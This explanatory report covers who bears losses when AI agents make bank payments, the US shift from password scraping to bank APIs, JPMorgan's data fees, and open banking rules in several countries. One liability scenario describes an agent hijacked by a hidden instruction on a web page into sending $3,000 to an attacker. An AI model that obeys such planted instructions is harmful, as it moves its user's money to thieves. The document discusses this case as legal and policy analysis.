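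Josh Daniell, a co-founder of the aggregator Akahu, called the banks' obligations "grey". He thought a bank would still have to refund a loss it caused, unless the customer's own actions had caused or contributed to it. Westpac partly funded Akahu while telling customers that using it breached their terms, and POLi's Jeff Skidmore said that banks worked with his company to keep its service running. A bank that supports such a service has a weak case for blaming customers who use it, but a customer may have to go to the Ombudsman to argue this.

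### Four ways to lose $3,000

Suppose $3,000 leaves a US customer's checking account by bank transfer, and the customer reports it within two business days.

| What happened | Customer's loss | Who pays the rest | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A thief stole the password from the customer | Up to $50 | The bank | Settled by the regulation |
| (b) A thief stole it from an aggregator | Up to $50 | The bank, which may recover from the aggregator | Settled in CFPB guidance, though its example doesn't name aggregators |
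| (c) An AI agent misread an instruction | Probably $3,000 | Nobody, unless the operator or the recipient pays it back | Inferred from the rule for trusted people |
| (d) An attacker hijacked the agent | Probably up to $50, but possibly $3,000 | Probably the bank | Inferred, with good arguments on both sides |

In the EU, the bank would also refund most or all of the loss in (a). It would do the same in (b) if the aggregator was licensed, and the aggregator would compensate the bank if the aggregator was at fault for the breach. In New Zealand, a customer in (b) might have to argue about whether sharing the password contributed to the theft.

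For (c), suppose the customer tells an agent to pay a roofer $3,000, and it picks another saved payee with a similar name. The commentary on Regulation E gives a family member and a co-worker as examples of someone who exceeds the customer's authority. An AI agent isn't a "person" under the regulation, which defines the term as a human being or an organization, but the customer probably still bears the loss. If the company running the agent is the person the customer trusted, the customer is liable, just as with the housemate. If the agent is only the customer's tool, the customer made the transfer, so it doesn't count as unauthorized.

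The Ninth Circuit chose the second description in Amazon's case against Perplexity. It decided only a claim under the hacking law, so a judge in a banking case could disagree. The reasoning that protected Perplexity would hurt its customers in a banking case, because a payment to the wrong roofer would be the customer's own mistake.

Lawyers disagree about how certain this is. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, considers it "largely settled" that users who give their credentials to a human or an AI are responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association writes only that consumers "may be liable". The association's wording is better because the rule was written for people and, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* points out, courts have not yet applied the ordinary law of agents to autonomous AI.

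In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a lawyer, warns banks that they might have to pay for an AI agent's mistakes. Lande describes an AI tool that ordered $222 worth of chicken nuggets at McDonald's, and notes that Regulation E treats an "incorrect" transfer as an error that the bank must fix. A customer could also claim that the agent's operator obtained the card details by falsely promising that the agent would not make such mistakes.

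The first argument seems weak for the roofer, because the bank sent the money to the payee entered on its site. It would work if the agent had entered the right payee and the bank had paid someone else. The second argument could work against an operator that lied about its product, but an honest company whose agent sometimes fails has not committed fraud.

EU law would reach a similar result if the customer had approved the payment on a screen that showed the wrong name. If a licensed company had changed a correct instruction along the way, the bank would have to repay the customer and could claim the money from that company. In New Zealand, Daniell's view suggests that the customer would bear the loss, because the customer's choice of agent contributed to it.

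In (d), a hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent send $3,000 to an attacker. The customer didn't authorize the attacker and gained nothing, so the transfer looks unauthorized. In a similar CFPB example, a thief hacks a customer's phone and uses the payment app on it to send money, and the bank has to treat the transfer as unauthorized even though the app was the customer's own.

A bank could reply that the attacker never had the password, and that the agent made the transfer with access the customer had given it, just as the housemate did. The Consumer Bankers Association lists the case of a compromised agent among the questions that Regulation E leaves open. The phone is the better comparison, because the housemate chose to take the extra money, whereas an outsider took control of the agent. But a customer could still lose this argument.

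The outcome may depend on evidence that neither the customer nor the bank has. The bank sees the same login and the same transfer in (c) and (d). The operator's log could show whether the agent picked the wrong roofer or followed an attacker's instruction, and the difference is worth up to $2,950 to the customer. But the operator has an incentive to call the loss a hijacking, because the customer will then take the claim to the bank, whereas a customer who lost money to a mistake will probably blame the operator. The customer should therefore have a right to the full log, and the bank should be able to check it.

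A customer who stops using an agent should delete it, change the password and tell the bank. Under Regulation E, telling the bank ends the customer's liability for the agent's later transfers.

### Credit cards, wires and business accounts

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cap a customer's loss from unauthorized use of a credit card at $50. But a purchase also counts as authorized if the buyer had "apparent authority", meaning they reasonably looked entitled to use the card because of what the cardholder did. An agent that logs in to a shop with the customer's password and pays with the saved card could easily look entitled, even if it ignored the customer's instructions, so the $50 cap may not protect the customer.

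Another rule may help by letting customers dispute a credit card charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If an agent orders ten kettles instead of one, the customer can refuse the delivery and dispute the charge. The card issuer credits the customer after a reasonable investigation, and the shop usually bears the loss. A customer who sent a bank transfer to the wrong roofer has no equivalent right.

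Goodwin expects some customers to claim that they never accepted the goods when they simply dislike what the agent chose. Large shops can use contracts to make the agent's operator bear this risk, but small shops are less likely to have the bargaining power. Too many disputes can also lead a payment processor to penalize or drop a shop.

Regulation E covers debit cards. Visa, Mastercard and other networks also promise, with some exclusions, that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorized purchases. Benton explains that if the customer's account agreement includes this promise, the bank can't charge the customer more. But the promise covers only unauthorized purchases, so a customer whose agent misread an instruction has the same problem as with a bank transfer.

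Businesses have less protection. State commercial law governs their payment orders and all wire transfers. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally liable for the payment even if nobody authorized it. A bakery that lets an agent pay its suppliers should therefore set a strict payment limit with its bank.

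An agent that looks for the cheapest way to pay could also move a customer from a credit card to a payment method with weaker protection. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that new networks, including some that use cryptocurrency, may not offer the refunds that card networks do. The concern is sound, though the association's members earn money from cards. An agent should tell the customer what protection they would lose and ask before it changes how they pay.

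### Who should pay for an agent's mistakes

In the fall of 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association gathered banks, AI companies, shops, regulators and consumer advocates to discuss payments by AI agents. A small minority favored new legislation, while several participants thought it was too early to regulate. The association suggested that the industry write private rules like those of the card networks. It admitted that under existing law customers could bear the losses from costly mistakes, and that they might have little recourse if they were harmed before new rules took effect.

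One participant suggested state licenses for AI companies. A licensed company might have to post a bond to cover customers' losses. But the association cites an estimate that a company moving money can need two years and more than $1 million to get licenses in 49 states. Another proposal was to certify agents and let card networks and shops refuse those that failed. Certification could be quicker than licensing, but the companies that wrote the standards might favor themselves.

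One participant proposed a dispute process like the one for credit reports, in which a customer could ask for the data behind an agent's decision and challenge it. The association worried that this would be slow and might expose trade secrets. But to dispute a missing $3,000, the customer needs only the instruction, the pages the agent saw and the actions it took, not the design of the model.

The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America also took part, but the paper doesn't attribute remarks to individual participants, so we can't tell from it what they wanted. The CFPB reported that one consumer advocate, commenting on the 2024 data rule, wanted clear liability for companies that hold customers' data because it would give those companies more reason to protect the data. The argument is even stronger for AI agents, because a customer can't make a model read payee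 names more carefully, but the model's operator can, or can add a check before the payment goes out.

Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked in June 2026 whether the law was ready for an agent that makes an unauthorized payment. In the exchange, published as his *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, agreed that regulators and Congress should consider the question carefully. She also asked "who is a consumer in that situation?" but didn't propose a rule for dividing the loss.

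Goodwin thinks the harder disputes will be between customers and the companies that provide agents. The firm gives the example of an agent that books a flight exactly as instructed, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The customer never specified a longer connection, but nobody would choose that flight. The firm advises operators to record what the customer approved, define how much discretion the agent has, and pause before unusual payments.

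Visa's rules already require companies that provide agents for payments to register, verify the customer's instructions and keep records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further by creating signed records of the customer's instruction and of the particular purchase. A customer could use such a record to prove that they had named the right roofer. If the customer had only written "pay whoever we owe", the record would help the operator instead.

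Ordinary legal claims against the operator are a poor substitute for a clear rule. The operator's terms may require arbitration and prevent customers from suing together, and few people will hire a lawyer to recover $3,000. Participants at the bankers' meeting also doubted that customers could negotiate better terms. Robinhood, for example, makes customers bear the risk of the accounts it offers for agents.

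An operator could instead promise to repay money that its agent sent against the customer's instructions. The cost would depend on how often the agent failed. Suppose one million people each use an agent once a day, and the agent sends $3,000 to the wrong place in one session out of 100,000. The operator would repay $30,000 a day, or about $11 per customer per year. If the agent failed ten times as often, the cost would be about $110 per customer per year. An operator that finds the guarantee too expensive probably shouldn't let its agent send $3,000 without asking the customer first.

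The bank should refund money stolen by hijacking an agent, as it does for other thefts, and be able to recover it from the agent's operator if poor safeguards allowed the attack. The operator should pay when its agent departs from a clear instruction, and the customer should pay when the agent follows a careless one. In every case the customer should be able to go to the bank first because, as the CFPB reasoned, customers often don't know what went wrong.

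Banks would object that they have no contract with many operators, and home-built agents may have no operator at all. A duty to refund customers for every hijacking could then encourage banks to block agents. A bank could reduce its risk by letting customers set a low daily limit for payments by agents and asking them to confirm anything above it. People who build their own agents would still bear the cost of misread instructions, so they would have the most reason to keep that limit low.

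## Replacing the login with a dedicated connection

A bank can recover a loss more easily from a company it has a contract with. The main contracts between US banks and aggregators came out of a shift, starting around 2016, from customers' passwords to APIs. The companies negotiated this shift privately, with no regulation forcing them to, so it is a good test of whether websites and AI companies could do the same for agents.

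### One contract at a time

In the summer of 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to send customers' data through an API to Xero, an accounting software company, according to *One-off data-sharing deals aren't enough*, an American Banker opinion piece from about 2017. JPMorgan's agreement with Intuit followed within months. By 2020 Wells Fargo had signed 17 agreements, the latest with Yodlee, and Financial Planning reported that the bank planned to move 99 percent of financial apps' scraping to its API. Signing the contracts had taken Wells Fargo four years, and it expected to need about two more to connect Yodlee fully.

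Each contract covered how the aggregator would identify itself to the API, how customers would enroll, and which security and privacy rules applied. Brian Costello of Yodlee said that no two contracts were exactly the same, although all of them moved the customer's login to the bank's own page. Lawyers and engineers therefore had to repeat much of the work for each pair of bank and aggregator.

Even a bank with a working API could need years to move an aggregator onto it. Capital One introduced its API in 2017, but Plaid did not send all its Capital One requests through the API until May 18, 2021. JPMorgan Chase (2018) announced its contract with Plaid in October 2018. By May 2023, Plaid no longer scraped Capital One, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, or the military-focused bank USAA.

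Banks and aggregators both stood to gain from a dedicated connection. Banks got their customers' passwords out of other companies' databases and could show customers who had access. Wells Fargo's Control Tower, launched in 2018, lists the companies that receive a customer's data and lets the customer cut off any of them. Aggregators got connections that no longer broke when a bank changed its pages. Each side could also hurt the other. A bank could block an aggregator overnight, as several did in 2015, but its own customers would then complain that their apps had stopped working.

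### A shared format

A contract gave an aggregator permission to use a bank's API, but each bank could design its API differently. One might date a card payment by the day the customer paid, and another by the day the money left the account. The American Banker piece argued that a young startup could hardly write code for so many banks and negotiate with each of them.

FDX, which launched in October 2018, publishes a free specification that defines how software asks for data and how the bank labels each field in its reply. An aggregator that has written code for one bank can then reuse most of it at the next, though it still needs each bank's permission.

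On FDX's first anniversary, FF News' *Financial Data Exchange announces widespread adoption of U.S. open-banking AP* reported that 5.26 million people were benefiting. Two years later, in testimony to Congress, Carpenter (2021) reported 22 million accounts and called FDX "a roaring success". Later counts come from FDX's own announcements, including FDX (2024) and *114 Million Reasons to Keep Moving Forward on Industry-Led Standard*. The latest comes from BriefGlance's *Alkami's API Shift Signals a Safer, Smarter Future for Open Banking* (2026), which summarizes a press release.

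| Date | Accounts on the FDX standard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5.26 million (people) | FF News |
| September 2021 | 22 million | Carpenter |
| October 2022 | 42 million | FDX |
| March 2024 | 76 million | FDX |
| Spring 2025 | 114 million | FDX |
| Early 2026 | 130 million | BriefGlance |

One person can have several accounts, so we can't compare these figures with the CFPB's estimate that 100 million consumers had shared their data. Growth seems to have slowed, from 38 million accounts in the year to spring 2025 to about 16 million in the next. This may be because most large banks have already moved and the small ones remain. But the 16 million figure is secondhand, and FDX itself was still quoting 114 million accounts in April 2026.

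Plaid's progress in moving to APIs is hard to judge from its announcements. In November 2020, Plaid set a goal of having 75 percent of its traffic on APIs by the end of 2021. During 2021 it declined to tell Banking Dive how close it was. In May 2023, Plaid's *Building an Open Finance Future* reported that 75 percent of the company's connections, rather than its traffic, used APIs. A budgeting app's connection that updates every few hours produces far more traffic than a lender's that runs once, so the share of traffic on APIs could be much higher or lower than 75 percent.

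### What the APIs left out

According to the same Plaid post, a little over 3,200 institutions and fintech companies had access to the company's API program. In 2020 Plaid had covered more than 9,000 US banks and credit unions. So roughly a third of institutions had API access when APIs carried three-quarters of Plaid's connections. Customers of the others still had to give an aggregator their password or do without the app.

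Small banks had good reasons to adopt APIs more slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* notes that API connections are most common at larger banks and may cost small ones relatively more to build and maintain. The practical solution was to get the API from the company that already ran their online banking. Jack Henry, Alkami, Finastra and Q2 each serve many small institutions, so each can build a connection once for all of them. Plaid said an institution could join its program in as little as 24 hours. Even so, Alkami announced its shift from scraping to the FDX standard only in June 2026, three years after Plaid named it as a partner.

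APIs also return less data because they include only the fields the bank has chosen. Sacra's *The future of Plaid's $250M screen scraping business*, an investor research report, claims that large banks such as Capital One and Wells Fargo gave Plaid as little as 90 days of transactions, without further details about each one. Ninety days may be enough for a budgeting app, but a lender checking a freelancer's income would want at least a year. Sacra also reports that 40 percent of bank connections fail, but it doesn't separate APIs from scraping, so we can't use this figure to compare their reliability.

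The CFPB thought that banks might hold back data to protect their market position, and that apps might collect more than they needed. A bank that leaves out a field can be protecting the customer's privacy or keeping out a competitor. One way to tell is to check whether the bank uses the same data in its own products. If its budgeting tool uses a year of history, the bank has a weak argument for giving outside apps only 90 days.

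### JPMorgan's price list

A bank can't easily bill a scraper that logs in as the customer. Once an aggregator depends on the bank's API, the bank can count every request and charge for it. JPMorgan, which had moved all of Plaid's traffic to its API by 2023, told aggregators in July 2025 that it planned to start charging them.

JPMorgan was receiving about 2 billion requests a month for customer data, according to *JPMorgan reopens fight with fintechs, crypto over fees for customer data* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by InvestmentNews. A spokesperson complained that "data middlemen" took this data for free, 90 percent of the time without a customer request, and then sold it. Jamie Dimon had argued in April that outside companies should pay for access to the banking system, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access*.

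Under the first proposed price list, Plaid could have owed $300 million a year, according to a CNBC estimate in EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s data-sharing deal with Plaid legitimizes fee model*. A person who had seen the terms told Bloomberg that in at least one case the price exceeded the revenue from a transaction by 1,000 percent, which means paying $11 for every dollar earned.

Shares in the largest fintech companies fell by as much as 6.5 percent. PNC said it would consider similar charges, while Goldman Sachs had no plans to charge. Retailers joined fintech and crypto groups in asking President Trump to oppose the fees, because shops want customers to pay by bank transfer and JPMorgan planned a higher rate for payment requests. The CFPB's 2024 rule would have banned such fees, but a judge had put the rule's deadline on hold at the bureau's request.

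In September 2025, Plaid and JPMorgan renewed their contract, which included "a pricing structure", according to Financial IT's *JPMorganChase and Plaid Announce an Extension to Their Data Access Agreement* (2025). Both companies confirmed to Bloomberg Government that Plaid would pay, but not how much (*Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud*, 2025). Plaid said the deal would not change what it charged its own customers, according to Banking Dive. Meanwhile, the Financial Technology Association, which has Plaid on its board, maintained that the law prohibited such fees.

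By mid-November JPMorgan had also signed updated contracts with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya. These three companies and Plaid accounted for more than 95 percent of the requests, according to EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out*. FinTech Weekly's *JPMorgan Sets Paid Terms for Fintech Data Access After New Aggregator Deals* reported that JPMorgan lowered its first offer and that the aggregators learned more about how it would handle their requests. A JPMorgan spokesman said "the free market worked," according to Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025).

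That description is generous, because an aggregator can't buy a Chase customer's transactions from another bank. Its only alternative was to go back to scraping a bank that would try to block it. Still, customers whose apps stopped working might have blamed JPMorgan, which probably helps explain why the price came down. Nobody outside the companies knows the final price or what a request costs JPMorgan to answer, so we can't tell whether the fee covers the bank's costs or makes it a large profit.

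Jim McCarthy, a founding member of the CFPB, supported "pricing the work, not the bytes" in American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*. Under this sensible compromise, a bank could charge a published fee when a company relies on its checks, such as confirming who owns an account, but customers' basic data would stay free. Other banks may not wait for such a rule. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025) reports that Justin Schardin, an analyst at CFRA, expected the Plaid deal to make other banks and aggregators more willing to accept payment.

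### How often the software checks

JPMorgan planned to charge for each request, so the cost to an app would depend mainly on how many requests it makes. UBS analysts estimated in July 2025 that aggregators charged apps as little as 5 cents to check a balance and as much as $1.25 to link a new account.

We can estimate the price per request from JPMorgan's first price list. The bank reported 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, or about 22.7 billion a year at that rate. If all of them had come from Plaid, the $300 million annual bill that CNBC estimated would work out to 1.3 cents each. Plaid sent only some of them, so if CNBC's estimate was right, the average price must have been higher. JPMorgan later agreed to lower prices.

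| How often the software checks one account | Requests per year | Cost at 1.3 cents | Cost at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 365 | $4.75 | $18.25 |
| Every six hours | 1,460 | $19 | $73 |
| Every hour | 8,760 | $114 | $438 |
| Every five minutes | 105,120 | $1,367 | $5,256 |

A budgeting app that charges $5 a month could afford to check once a day at either price, but at 5 cents it would lose money if it checked every six hours. An AI agent like the one in FDX's example, which requests the full history every five minutes, would cost its operator over $1,300 a year for a single account.

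Even small fees add up for an organization that charges its users little or nothing. SaverLife, a nonprofit whose app rewards people for saving, has hundreds of thousands of mostly low-income members. If it checked 200,000 accounts once a day and every bank charged 1.3 cents each time, it would owe about $950,000 a year.

A fee discourages waste. Most customers' accounts change a few times a day at most, so nearly all of the 288 daily checks would return nothing new, and an operator that pays nothing for them has little reason to check less often. But a bank could avoid the wasted checks without a fee by sending a message whenever a transaction appears. A customer with 60 transactions a month would generate 720 messages a year, and the app would have newer data than it gets from hourly checks.

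Banks should therefore allow a few free checks a day, plus any the customer personally requests, and charge only for requests beyond that. The operator of an agent that checks at sensible times would then pay no fees.

### AI assistants on the same connections

To read account data, the large AI companies have mostly joined the system that aggregators and banks had already built. In May 2026 OpenAI let US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan link their accounts through Plaid, so that ChatGPT can show their spending, investments, subscriptions and upcoming bills (Quartz, 2026). Perplexity also uses Plaid. Anthropic's Claude has a personal finance feature too, though its privacy settings differ from ChatGPT's, according to *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026).

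Plaid told American Banker (*OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*) that its link to ChatGPT works the same way as its links to every other company it serves. ChatGPT can't access full account numbers, so a thief who took over someone's ChatGPT account would lack the number needed for the small-deposit trick that Krebs described.

Other companies ask for access only when a conversation requires it. Sierra's customer-service agents can now ask to connect a customer's bank account through Plaid during a conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026). A customer asking about refinancing a loan, for example, can share their account when the agent needs real figures. This suits agents better than asking for everything at signup, because the customer can see why the agent needs the data.

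Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed and the Linux Foundation now governs. A service publishes a list of tools, such as one that returns recent transactions, and the information each tool needs. The agent's program reads this list, the model picks a tool and fills in the account and dates, and the service returns the records. FDX gives Era and Truthifi as examples of companies that connect MCP to APIs. MCP doesn't give the agent any rights at the bank, so somebody still has to get a token from the customer.

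Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance?* explains why that step is awkward for an agent that works alone. Getting a token usually requires a person to visit the bank's login page, and in the European Union the customer also has to renew access every 180 days. The article suggests that the bank could instead contact the customer separately, for example on their phone, while the agent waits. Responding about twice a year would be a small burden, and it would give the customer a chance to notice that an old assistant still has access.

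### Reading without paying

An AI assistant can read accounts through these connections but can rarely act on them, because most North American banks allow actions only under special arrangements with particular partners. As a result, ChatGPT's finance feature can't move money, pay bills, make trades, change account settings, or open or close an account, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*.

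An agent that has to pay someone therefore bypasses the bank's website, and can use the customer's card at the shop, as a person would. Bonk (2026) reports in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* that OpenAI introduced a wallet in November 2026 that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases.

A card number is much like a password, since an agent that has it can try to spend the customer's money at any shop. That same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan was blocking agents that shop with a card number the customer gave them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

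Stripe lets agents pay with a virtual card that works only once, so a thief who steals the number after the purchase can't use it. But shops complain that card networks class it as a commercial card, which costs more to accept. That gives shops a reason to turn these agents away. JPMorgan customers' agents may also pay with another bank's card because the JPMorgan card doesn't work. In a PYMNTS survey, 52 percent of consumers wanted to choose how to pay when an agent reached the checkout with a $300 purchase.

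Several companies are building dedicated channels for shopping. OpenAI and Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets agents buy things for users. Google, Shopify and others developed the Universal Commerce Protocol, which standardizes how agents deal with shops. Mastercard's Agent Pay supplies payment credentials for purchases that agents start. FDX considers all of these adjacent to its own work because they cover paying a shop, not access to a bank account. They would not help an agent move a user's savings to a better account, for example.

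Banks in the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates have shown that a payment channel is possible. Their customers can authorize variable recurring payments, whose amounts change within limits the customer has approved. Nordic APIs describes how an agent might use a similar permission to move money from a current account to the savings account with the best interest rate whenever the current account holds more than £5,000.

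A bank could enforce the first half of that instruction itself, because it knows the balance and can refuse any transfer that would take the account below £5,000 or send money to an account that isn't on the customer's list. It can't easily check that the agent chose the best rate. The article accepts that much of such a permission would need to be in fixed fields the bank can check, rather than in the customer's own words. North American banks could start with transfers between a customer's own accounts, where the money stays with the customer even if the agent makes a poor choice.

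### Why agents might go back to passwords

FDX's warning that agents may return to passwords applies to limited data as well as rigid permissions. A customer might ask an assistant how much they spent on medical bills last year. If the API returns 90 days of transactions and the bank's website shows two years, only an agent with the password can answer. The customer won't care which method the agent used, and will probably prefer the assistant that could answer.

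Aggregators had a stronger reason to stop scraping than AI companies do. FDX notes that aggregators found it hard to keep their scripts working and to avoid being blocked, but agents largely escape both problems.

An API still has advantages for the operator. An agent might need eight screenshots to log in to a website, close an advertisement and find a balance, but only one API request to get the same balance in a labeled field. The advantage shrinks if the bank charges for requests, because the operator pays only for computing when the agent uses the website. A high API price therefore encourages operators to have agents log in with passwords, which is the behavior the bank most wants to stop.

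Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity will probably keep the largest AI companies on APIs, and some of their tools already refuse to log in to banks. The people most likely to give an agent their bank password are those who build their own agents, and they will choose whichever method is more convenient. They can't use an API that is open only to registered companies, however good its data is. Banks could let customers create a read-only token for their own software, as programmers do on many websites, which would be safer than leaving a password in a chat history.

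FDX is considering an "agent-safe" version of its API, with a limited set of requests and permissions designed for agents. In April it asked for input on whether this was worth doing and what would persuade AI companies to adopt it, and it received 30 submissions totaling more than 500 pages. As of July, it planned to start work on formal standards in October. FDX's original standard took years to reach most connections, and agents are already in use, so banks that wait for a finished version will have to deal with password logins in the meantime.

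### Which site operators will build one

The move to APIs was manageable for JPMorgan because four companies sent nearly all its requests, so a handful of contracts covered almost everyone. Banks could find the move similarly manageable with AI agents if most people use assistants from a few large companies that connect through Plaid or a similar service.

Outside banking, whether a site operator offers a dedicated connection depends on what it earns from people looking at its pages. A shop that makes money from advertisements and suggested products loses some of that income when an agent sends an order directly, which helps explain Amazon's resistance. A small shop that few people visit has much less to lose and could gain customers from an assistant that recommends it. If its platform, such as Shopify, supports a shopping protocol, the shop can use that instead of building its own connection,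 just as small banks got their APIs from Jack Henry or Q2.

A power company has little to sell on its bill-payment page, so it would lose nothing by offering an API. It also has little reason to pay for one while agents can use the existing page. One panelist at FDX's July webinar said that building new infrastructure could take significant time and money, and that companies generally want something that works with what they already have. A cheaper first step would be to let customers authorize an agent, or a relative who handles their bills, to view and pay bills without being able to change the account.

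## Writing rules for access

Outside banking, site operators mostly decide for themselves whether to build a connection for agents. Several governments took that choice away from banks by giving customers a legal right to share their account data with other companies, usually called open banking. Open banking has more than 15 million users in the United Kingdom, but Australia's system was expensive and few customers tried it, and a court put the US rule on hold before any bank had to follow it.

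### The European Union

PSD2, an EU directive that has applied since January 2018, lets a licensed company read a customer's payment account, or start a payment from it, if the customer agrees. The bank can't insist on a contract first, so in practice it can't charge for this access either.

The hardest argument was about scraping. In early 2017 the European Banking Authority, which drafted the technical standards, wanted to end it once a bank offered a dedicated interface. Fintech companies objected that banks would then control the only way in and have little reason to keep it working. The European Commission added a fallback for when the interface failed, though the authority opposed it.

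Under the final standards, in force since September 2019, a bank can build a dedicated interface or let licensed companies use the same pages as its customers. A dedicated interface must be as reliable as those pages. If a budgeting company makes five requests in a row for a customer's transactions and gets no reply to them within 30 seconds, it can presume that the interface is down and log in through the customer pages, as long as it still identifies itself to the bank.

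A bank can ask its national regulator for an exemption from this requirement. It has to show, among other things, that outside companies have tested the interface and used it widely for at least three months. This is a clever incentive because banks have to make the new interface work before they can close the old route.

The quality of access still varied. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority published a list of obstacles that banks had to remove, such as making customers prove their identity twice for one connection or type in their account number by hand. The directive also covers only payment accounts, so a European app that shows a customer's pension or mortgage may still ask for a password.

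The standards limit how often software can check an account. A company can make up to four unattended checks a day, or more if the bank agrees, but has no such limit when the customer is actively asking for the data. An assistant could therefore check an account to answer a customer's question in a chat, but requesting the full history every five minutes while the customer sleeps would break the rule.

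In June 2023 the Commission proposed replacing much of PSD2 with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Banks would normally have to offer a dedicated interface but would no longer need to keep a permanent fallback. If the interface failed and the bank offered no quick alternative, a company could ask the regulator for permission to use the customer pages. Customers would also get a dashboard showing who has access to their accounts. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on November 27, 2025. The new rules will apply only after a transition of more than a year, so PSD2 still governs access.

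### The order to nine British banks

In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that the older, larger banks did not have to compete hard for customers. It estimated that the average personal customer could save £92 a year by switching. In February 2017 it ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to adopt a single standard for sharing data, and to pay for an organization to develop it. British fintech companies therefore avoided much of what slowed American aggregators, which negotiated with one bank at a time and then had to handle each bank's own format.

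The nine banks had until January 13, 2018. Several missed the date, and the CMA gave them new deadlines. The CMA could do this easily because the order named each bank and stated what that bank had to deliver.

Most customers started using open banking long after the interfaces were available. The UK had about 1 million open banking users in January 2020, 7 million in January 2023 and more than 15 million in July 2025. The policy would have looked like a failure after its first year.

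The UK kept the PSD2 rules when it left the EU, including one that annoyed customers by making them log in at their bank every 90 days to keep an app connected. Since 2022, the app has been able to ask the customer to confirm instead. This is convenient, but it weakens the check if an AI assistant answers for the customer.

Licensed companies in the UK must now identify themselves to the bank, so they can no longer log in to a payment account while posing as the customer. As in the EU, scraping continues for savings, pensions and other accounts the rules don't cover.

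### Australia and Canada

Australia's Consumer Data Right became law in 2019 and reached the four largest banks in July 2020. Like the European system, it has accredited companies, a common standard and free access to the required data. But Australia left scraping legal and unrestricted.

Few customers used the new system. A review commissioned by the Australian Banking Association found that 0.31 percent of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023, after the industry had spent about A$1.5 billion. The banks had an interest in making the scheme look like poor value, but even a figure several times higher would be low after three and a half years.

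A lender that could already use an applicant's password to collect their transactions had little reason to seek accreditation. Scraping was not the only cause, because long consent screens and strict rules on passing data to others also made the system harder to use than it needed to be.

In 2022 an independent review recommended banning scraping wherever the data right offered a viable alternative. The Treasury sought views on this in a 2023 discussion paper, but no ban followed directly. In 2024 the government focused on making the data right cheaper and simpler. A ban before those changes would have pushed lenders and budgeting apps onto a system that many of them found inadequate.

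The Canadian government estimated that about 9 million people, more than a fifth of the population, shared their financial data by giving out their banking logins. Parliament passed the first part of its Consumer-Driven Banking Act in 2024. *Feds release proposed open banking regulations* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that draft rules published in June 2026 would require banks to share account and transaction data on request, but that the system had no clear launch date. Until the system launches, customers who want a budgeting app will often have to keep sharing their passwords.

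### The American rule

The US law dates from 2010, but the CFPB did not issue its rule until October 2024. The rule required banks to build an interface for outside software and to supply transactions, balances, upcoming bills and the account details needed to start a payment. The interface had to answer at least 99.5 percent of requests properly each month. Two years of history was enough to meet the requirement for transactions, far more than the 90 days that some banks reportedly gave Plaid.

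Access was free for the apps and aggregators. Each authorization lasted a year at most, and if a customer canceled sooner, the company had to delete their data. The largest banks had until April 2026 to comply and the smallest until April 2030, according to Banking Dive. A JPMorgan spokesperson called the rule "open season for more fraud and scams."

The bureau tried to move the industry away from shared passwords by making banks provide a better alternative, according to Kelley Drye's *CFPB Pushes Move to an Open Banking System*. It did not ban scraping, and small banks were exempt, so their customers could have gone on sharing passwords.

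### Why the court froze it

Forcht Bank in Kentucky, the state's bankers' association and the Bank Policy Institute sued the CFPB on the day it completed the rule. Under the new administration, the CFPB agreed with them and asked the court to strike the rule down. It later said it would write a new rule instead. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group that had joined the case, was the only party still defending the rule.

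On October 29, 2025, Judge Danny Reeves of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky put the deadlines on hold and barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished rewriting it. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) is a preliminary ruling, so he had to decide only which side was likely to win.

Reeves thought the banks would probably succeed in arguing that Congress had given the right to consumers themselves, not to commercial companies they authorize. He also thought the CFPB had probably failed to consider how four parts of the rule would together affect security. Banks had to share payment details, they had to check outside companies, they could refuse access over security only in narrow circumstances, and the bureau had decided not to prohibit scraping.

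The banks argued against the rule on the grounds that scraping would survive it, but the order then removed the main federal pressure to replace scraping.

The cost of compliance also counted in the banks' favor because they could not have recovered it later, according to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking* (2025). The CFPB had estimated that cost at up to $47 million a year. If CNBC's estimate was right, Plaid alone would have paid more than six times as much under JPMorgan's first price list. The CFPB's figure may have been too low, but a fee that large looks hard to justify as recovering the cost of the interface.

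### The proposal at the White House

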